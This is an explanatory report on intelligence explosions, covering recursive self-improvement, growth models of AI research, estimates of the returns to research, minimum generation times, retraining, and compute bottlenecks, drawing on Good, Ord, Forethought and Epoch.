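# Would an intelligence explosion be sudden, and is its unpredictability the main risk?

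## What an intelligence explosion is and what is disputed about it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. Machines that are good at AI research build machines that are even better at it, and progress that would once have taken years takes months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1959 and named it in 1965. For decades afterwards, people discussed it mostly on internet forums and in popular books rather than in universities.

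The possibility of an intelligence explosion is now a policy question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even those who take the possibility seriously disagree about how sudden the acceleration would be, whether anyone could prevent it, and what the danger is.

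### Good's argument

Good (1965) favoured building an ultraintelligent machine. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
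4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than humans could ever design. Because humans designed that machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

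But such a sequence may produce only a small total improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better still, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and the premises don't guarantee them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds, since ideas may get harder to find or the process may run short of some other input.

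In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that very fast growth is possible but agreed that the open question is how much new ability each round of improvement produces. If each round produces too little, the process is a "fizzle". If it produces just enough to keep the process going, the result is a "combustion", a gradual acceleration of economic growth. Only a much larger return leads to an explosion. Good's argument also doesn't specify how long a round of design takes. Its four steps would be the same whether a round took ten years or ten minutes.

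### Recursive self-improvement

The process in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next designs. For example, company figures cited by Chan and colleagues show that AI systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. That work helps produce the next models, and a more capable model can do a larger share of the work on its successor.

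Authors define recursive self-improvement differently. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, because people have always used tools to make better tools, while a recent one requires AI to have taken over all of the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains soon stop or explode. This broad use usefully separates the process from its result. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already under way, and an intelligence explosion is one of the things it might lead to.

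### What would count as an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term much more modestly, for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines the software-driven kind as AI progress that keeps accelerating with no growth in computing power or human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers technology as a whole and argues that AI research effort could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

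The definition matters because two people with identical expectations for every month until 2029 may still disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion by then, if one of them denies it on the grounds that nothing physical goes to infinity. Any trouble would also start long before infinity. This report therefore uses the term as Chan and colleagues do, for an acceleration driven by AI improving AI, in which years of progress at the earlier pace fit into months or less. For example, it would be an intelligence explosion if AI systems that had been improving by a steady amount each year improved by three times that amount in four months because of their own research. An intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of computer chips unchanged, is a *software* intelligence explosion.

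### Jumps, accelerations and singularities

Good's metaphor suggests something sudden, and people often say that an intelligence explosion would be "discontinuous", which can mean three different things. A measure of AI ability that starts at 1 and has been doubling every year can illustrate the differences.

| End of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
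| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 512 |
| Smooth acceleration | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Singularity | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – |

A *jump* is a single step far above what the earlier trend predicted. In the fourth year, ability rises from 8 to 256 instead of the predicted 16. Going from 16 to 256 takes four more doublings, so the jump equals four years of progress at the earlier rate. Growth then returns to its old pace. Of the three cases, only this one is strictly a "discontinuity".

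With *smooth acceleration*, ability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on. In the eighth year it doubles eight times, so two years of progress at the original pace take three months, which is an intelligence explosion. Even so, every year follows the same pattern. The fifth year has five doublings, as many as the step from 8 to 256, but anyone who had seen one, two, three and then four doublings in the earlier years would have expected five.

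A *singularity*, in the mathematical sense, is a finite date at which some quantity in a model goes to infinity. The bottom row follows a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This curve lies below even the plain trend until about four months before the end.

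Hardly anyone expects the infinity itself. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field does, and takes a singularity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier date. There is a precedent for such a failure, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is still finite. (Some authors use "singularity" more loosely. Chalmers uses it for the intelligence explosion itself, infinite or not.)

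### Fast and slow takeoffs

"Fast" describes how much ability rises over a period of time, while "discontinuous" describes how far one step departs from the steps before it. In the table, ability after five years is 64 times higher with smooth acceleration than with the jump, so smooth acceleration is much faster. A jump followed by ten years of standstill would be discontinuous but would not lead to fast growth.

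The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth intelligence explosion to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep. The essay is about a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

The smooth path also lets developers study systems at every level between 8 and 256 and learn from mistakes with them, though perhaps for only a few weeks at each level. After a jump from 8 to 256, nobody has worked with a system at any level in between.

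Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed has two well-known definitions. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be smooth, proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

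Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. The same takeoff can also fall into different categories under the two schemes. If it lasted five years, with growth building up steadily, it could be slow by Christiano's definition and would be moderate by Bostrom's.

A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would apparently have precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies a general form of the test to historical estimates of world output and finds two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other case, which rests on much sparser data,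 falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Nothing since 3000 BC qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows a weakness in the test, which is that AI can develop steadily while its effect on total output looks abrupt. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays at 100. The yearly totals are then 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The first one-year doubling of output starts from a total of about 113, with no four-year doubling before it. The test therefore classes this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout.

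*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will take Christiano's term "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is further away. It may well be nearer, because on the smooth path weaker systems already speed up research, so the acceleration starts earlier. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which describe the shape of the curve without implying a date.

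### Three claims that do not depend on each other

People often combine three claims about an intelligence explosion: that it would be sudden, with a sharp jump in ability, that it is inevitable, and that it is dangerous mainly because nobody can predict it. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

Something can be sudden and still be both predictable and avoidable. Yudkowsky describes the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Below a certain size, the neutron level in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks settles down; above it, the level keeps climbing. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross this threshold between layers 56 and 57. The team put neutron-absorbing rods in the pile as they added layer 57, later drew one out in steps, and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The threshold was sharp, but Fermi knew where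 it was, and the team could have prevented the reaction by leaving the rods in. As Yudkowsky himself says, nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood uranium, but that ignorance does not follow from the sharpness of a threshold.

An inevitable explosion could be smooth and easy to foresee. Rival companies and states might each automate AI research because the others were doing it, and be unable to stop, while AI ability rose along a curve that forecasters tracked from year to year. A strong argument for an explosion also does not make it inevitable. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of inclination to build it, and active prevention.

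Finally, a gradual, avoidable process might still be dangerous mainly because nobody could foresee its results. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. But an explosion could also be dangerous even if its course were predictable. Chan and colleagues worry about capabilities growing faster than society can adapt, humans losing control of AI systems, and checks on power eroding. A government that knew exactly when an intelligence explosion would happen could still use it to overwhelm its rivals. Good (1959) had earlier written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that whether the explosion led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. If that is right, most of the danger would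 remain even if people could forecast the explosion perfectly.

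## How the self-improvement loop speeds up or slows down

Good's argument leaves open how much each round of self-improvement adds and how long a round takes. Most recent work on intelligence explosions deals with the size of the gains, using a model of research borrowed from economics. The length of a round has received less attention, although it determines whether growth can go to infinity.

### The standard model of research

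The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises the level of technology. As Ord writes it, the central equation is:

rate of improvement of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas or get in each other's way.

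The positive exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, then once technology is 16 times better, the same number of researchers improves it by half the percentage each year. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps slowing. In Jones's account, technology rose exponentially only because the number of researchers did too.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

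If AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on how many copies can run on the available chips. Let C be the amount of compute, and let A now be the efficiency of AI software. Then L = C × A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Better software now makes the next improvement harder to find, but it also supplies more researchers to look for it. If the stock of chips is fixed, only A changes, and the rate of improvement is a constant times A^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. At p = 1, software improves exponentially. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and above 1 it is faster and reaches infinity at a finite date.

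The returns to research, r, are λ/β. This is how many times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either of them shows whether progress accelerates, but r alone doesn't show how quickly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, and the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of software. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.1, and the pace takes ten doublings to double. (Readers of the papers should beware that Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent.)

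*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the balance with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

- Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles.
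- Suppose instead that they take 3 papers and 4.5 papers. The doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and all later doublings together fit into the first eight months.

Ideas get harder to find whether progress speeds up or slows down. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because there are now twice as many researchers to write them.

The growth equation allows the same calculation for any p. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

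| Growth exponent p | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Infinity arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 months | 7.0 years | never |
| 1 | 6 months | 5.0 years | never |
| 1.1 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 8 days | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At p = 1.1, software reaches that level only 15 months sooner than with steady exponential growth. At p = 1.5, the singularity comes less than three weeks after the tenth doubling.

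No row of the table contains a jump. At p = 1.5, the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, including the extremely fast ones at the end.

The model leaves out gains in intelligence, an important factor that nobody has modelled well. Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do whichever helped more.

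### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in human research effort. The best data come from image recognition. Forethought cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in the field to measure effort. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

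Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, while in this scenario the supply stays fixed.

The two ends of such a range lead to very different rates of progress. If software first doubles in a month, and we ignore duplicated effort, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with r = 0.7, but 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days with r = 3. Even with r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Forethought roughly compares this to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems in early 2025, including gains from better chips and higher spending. So once AI can do all AI research, progress could be hard to cope with even if it slows down.

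Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from Epoch's 1.4 and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r becomes |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also allows smarter models, not just more copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
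| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and the paper puts the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60%. Much of this rests on judgement. For example, the first adjustment counts a doubling in training efficiency as worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the figure were 1.7 and the other adjustments changed in the same proportion, r would be about 1.0, on the border between acceleration and fizzle. The evidence shows that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but it doesn't settle which side of the border AI research is on.

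### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The idea of putting machine researchers into a growth equation predates this literature. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) began with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Speed then grows exponentially if humans add knowledge at a steady rate, but goes to infinity at a finite date if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed.

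Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed how the date depends on the growth exponent. If time is scaled so that the starting growth rate is 1, the model reaches infinity at time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for 1.1, and time 100 for 1.01. The date gets later as the exponent approaches 1, but it is finite for every exponent above 1.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, which is a feature only of equations that raise A to a fixed power. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to A × log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. If the logarithm doubles every year, for example, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10 million billion.

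Doublings keep getting shorter with A × log A too, but they shrink more slowly than with a fixed power above 1. With the fixed power, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time of the one before, so the total time is finite. With A × log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of these equations gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back,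 and a little duplicated effort could slow growth to an exponential rate or below.

Accelerating growth therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is approaching. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would still be finite at every date.

### Why the length of a round matters

All these equations treat self-improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. The howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises once in each of those intervals. Steps that short hardly matter, but a round of AI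 development can take months or years.

If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however large the gains are. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If instead each round takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A stays finite because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

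Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth in rounds leads to a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time is infinite, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds just 1/n to A.

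The example also shows that the word "singularity" is little help in predicting the near future. In the second case, the rounds take about 100 years in total, and hardly anything happens for most of that time. In the first case, if A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 after four rounds, which take just over two years.

### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round

The clearest case of each round of improvement taking less time than the last is in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would drop to two years, and would keep falling as the number of artificial scientists grew.

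That community's growth depended on spending. Solomonoff calculated that the equations would reach infinity after 4.62 years if a year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, as much computing capacity as the entire human computer science community. With a hundredth of that budget, it would take 21.51 years. Solomonoff didn't believe growth would actually become infinite, but thought that with a tenth of the larger budget, growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely.

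Ord simplified this model to get the four-year version in the previous section, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. His version meets both conditions of the theorem. But suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need at least that long to produce new chips.

| Computing speed | Reached with no minimum | Reached with a three-month minimum |
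|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 32 | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 1,024 | just under 4 years | 5.25 years |
| About 1 million | just under 4 years | 7.75 years |
| Infinite | 4 years | never |

The three-month minimum has no effect on the first four doublings. After that, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, so there is no singularity. This is still an intelligence explosion, because a doubling that used to take two years now takes three months. If the minimum were one year, doublings would never come more than twice as fast as they did at the start. How short the rounds can get therefore matters far more than whether a singularity is possible.

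Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can take seconds to redesign its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

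An intelligence explosion might then have four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and ability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and rounds get shorter. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, the third phase would be a straight line, but there would be no jump in either case. The explosion could be dangerous even if the second phase were short. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

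### Does retraining set the minimum?

Training is the most obvious candidate for a minimum time that each round of self-improvement must take. In early 2025, developers needed about three months to train a leading model from scratch, and one to two years passed between major new models. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, progress could not keep accelerating for long.

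Davidson examined this objection in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. When training becomes twice as efficient, developers usually train a smarter model, but they could instead train an equally smart model in half the time. As research speeds up, they would use some of their efficiency gains this way.

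Davidson's rough central estimate is that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, since one doubling goes into shortening the training run, but the growth exponent p falls only from 1.2 to about 1.17. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining raises that to two, and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

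This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually, as AI speeds up their research. The note also models what happens if AI research becomes fully automated while training still takes 100 days. With one set of assumptions, software then goes to infinity in about 16 months, compared with five months if no retraining is necessary. If training takes 30 days at the start, it takes ten months. So the more suddenly automation arrives, the more retraining delays the explosion. Forethought considers an explosion that is over within ten months unlikely, unless training runs are already much shorter by then or developers find large improvements that don't require retraining, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding.

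Both calculations assume that training times can shrink towards zero, which Ord doubts. Unless training becomes more efficient, a developer needs ten times as many chips working in parallel to train a model in a tenth of the time, and there may be a limit to how many chips can share the work. If so, the need to retrain would rule out a singularity, but it would rule out an intelligence explosion only if the shortest possible training run were long or each new model were only slightly better than the last.

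Retraining also affects how sudden progress looks. Suppose a company's research doubles the ability of its AI every six months, and it releases a new model every six months, so each model is twice as good as the one before. Over several years, AI assistance gradually shortens the doubling time to one month, but the release schedule stays the same. Each new model is now 64 times as good as the one before, a gain that would have taken three years at the original pace. The public sees a jump, even though the company's research advanced smoothly.

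The company might have tested several systems between releases, but if each model takes most of the six months to train, even its own staff will have had little experience with anything between the old model and the new one. Ord lists such large steps between releases as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement. Their size depends partly on how often companies choose to release models.

### How fast and how far it could go

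Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation many times with different assumptions to find out how dramatic a software intelligence explosion might be. Each run begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Compute stays fixed from then on.

In a simple version of the growth model, 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster, would speed up software progress 15-fold, although they would do 900 times as much thinking. The extra researchers contribute a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. Their faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5, since it causes no duplication. In small surveys, AI researchers' estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 10-fold to 28-fold. Forethought deliberately chose lower values,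 from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The simulation also needs a limit on how much software can improve, because no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. To estimate this limit, Davidson and Houlden compared AI training with human learning. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28 calculations, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for the uncertainty, this leaves room for a 100-fold to million-fold gain in efficiency before AI learns as efficiently as a human.

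Humans are probably far from the limit of efficiency. They live too short a time to learn from much data, they spend little of that time on material relevant to AI research, and evolution had to build their brains from slow cells. Forethought guesses that software could become another 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient, which would bring the total gain to 6 to 16 factors of ten. At the recent rate of about one factor of ten a year, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

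The ceiling is the weakest part of the exercise. The largest gain that Epoch had measured was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling, so an explosion slows down well before it ends. The results were:

| Years of AI progress at the earlier pace | Chance that they fit into one year | Chance that they fit into four months |
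|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

Adding retraining changed these figures by no more than about two percentage points. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose to 32% in this version, probably because it also assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

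In the typical result, most of the speed comes from the eightfold boost at the start, and little comes from the feedback loop. The simulation assumes that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so eight years of software progress in one year equals four years of AI progress. That is already more than three years, without any further acceleration. The loop adds little because the median assumptions correspond to a growth exponent of only 1.05. Software would have to double 20 times before the pace doubled, and r would be falling throughout. The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes, in which the returns to research stay high for a long time and the ceiling is far away.

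In the main version, the full boost arrives on the day the automated researchers start work. This suddenly speeds up progress but doesn't cause a jump in ability. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether new systems are safe, and that no fundamentally new approach to AI appears. Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without such a new approach.

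The explosion could also end much earlier than the simulation suggests. Ord lists several possible ceilings besides the limits of intelligence itself. Even perfected neural networks may be far less capable than the best possible software. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows. The available training data may lack information about many skills, especially those people find hard to put into words. Or the first systems may have weaknesses that stop them from finding the next improvement. Two intelligence explosions starting from different systems could therefore end at very different levels.

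## How shortages of compute and human work can hold the loop back

A software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and they also need people until AI can do every part of the job. Either compute or human work could become a *bottleneck*, an input that limits the whole process however much there is of everything else. In the growth models above, though, the fixed stock of chips is only a mild handicap, because in those models enough AI researchers can make research go at any speed.

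### When more labour stops helping

A shortage matters less when something else can replace what is scarce. A taxi firm with ten cars gains little from an eleventh driver on the same shift, because cars and drivers are *complements*. Petrol and electric cars are *substitutes*, because the firm can make up for a lack of one with more of the other.

Economists describe the whole range between these cases with the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, with equal weights for the two inputs, it is:

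pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can produce any pace, even with no compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits the pace.

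With ρ = −0.5 and K = 1, the labour term is half of 1/√L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This leaves ½ to the power −2, so the ceiling is 4.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

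At ρ = −1, a tenfold increase in labour brings most of the possible gain, while at ρ = −0.2, even a thousandfold increase brings only a third of it. Once extra labour no longer helps, the pace of progress starts to fall because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Arguments for a compute bottleneck often start from data on manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a 2014 estimate for American factories by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. At that value, even unlimited AI labour would make progress less than six times as fast. The researchers argued that an explosion would then stall before software became ten times more efficient.

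Davidson replied in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is higher.

The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. In an explosion it would change by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also count workers without adjusting for how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best rather than its median one.

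Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Jones has suggested that people first have to make do with existing production methods, and later invent ones that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Adapting this way takes years in a factory. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, for example by relying on smaller experiments. They also need only one good route to better AI, so if large experiments are the bottleneck, they can look for improvements that don't require them.

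Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited researchers could optimise every step of training, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, and he doubts that the resulting speed-up would be less than tenfold. He has some doubts about even a thirtyfold ceiling. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement of what such researchers could do, not on measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

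The most important disagreement is about what is scarce. Research needs compute to run experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together. A sceptic can answer that the only useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software doesn't provide more of these. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen sharply, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

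### What AI companies spend their money on

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. Suppose this relative price falls by 1%. The two inputs are substitutes if companies respond by using over 1% more compute per employee, and complements if the increase is less than 1%. The percentage increase is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

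When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour could replace compute and limited compute would not cap progress. When they measured it in experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

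The same spending can support either answer to whether compute can replace labour. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, each calculation costs a tenth as much, while each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. A company that moves money from salaries to compute may then be replacing labour with cheaper compute, or paying more for experiments that labour can't replace.

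If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion requires returns to research above 1, as in the previous section. If ρ is exactly 0 and compute has half the weight, the returns to labour and compute together must exceed 2. If compute and labour are complements, AI labour can't cause an explosion unless ideas get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of humans could have caused one alone. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

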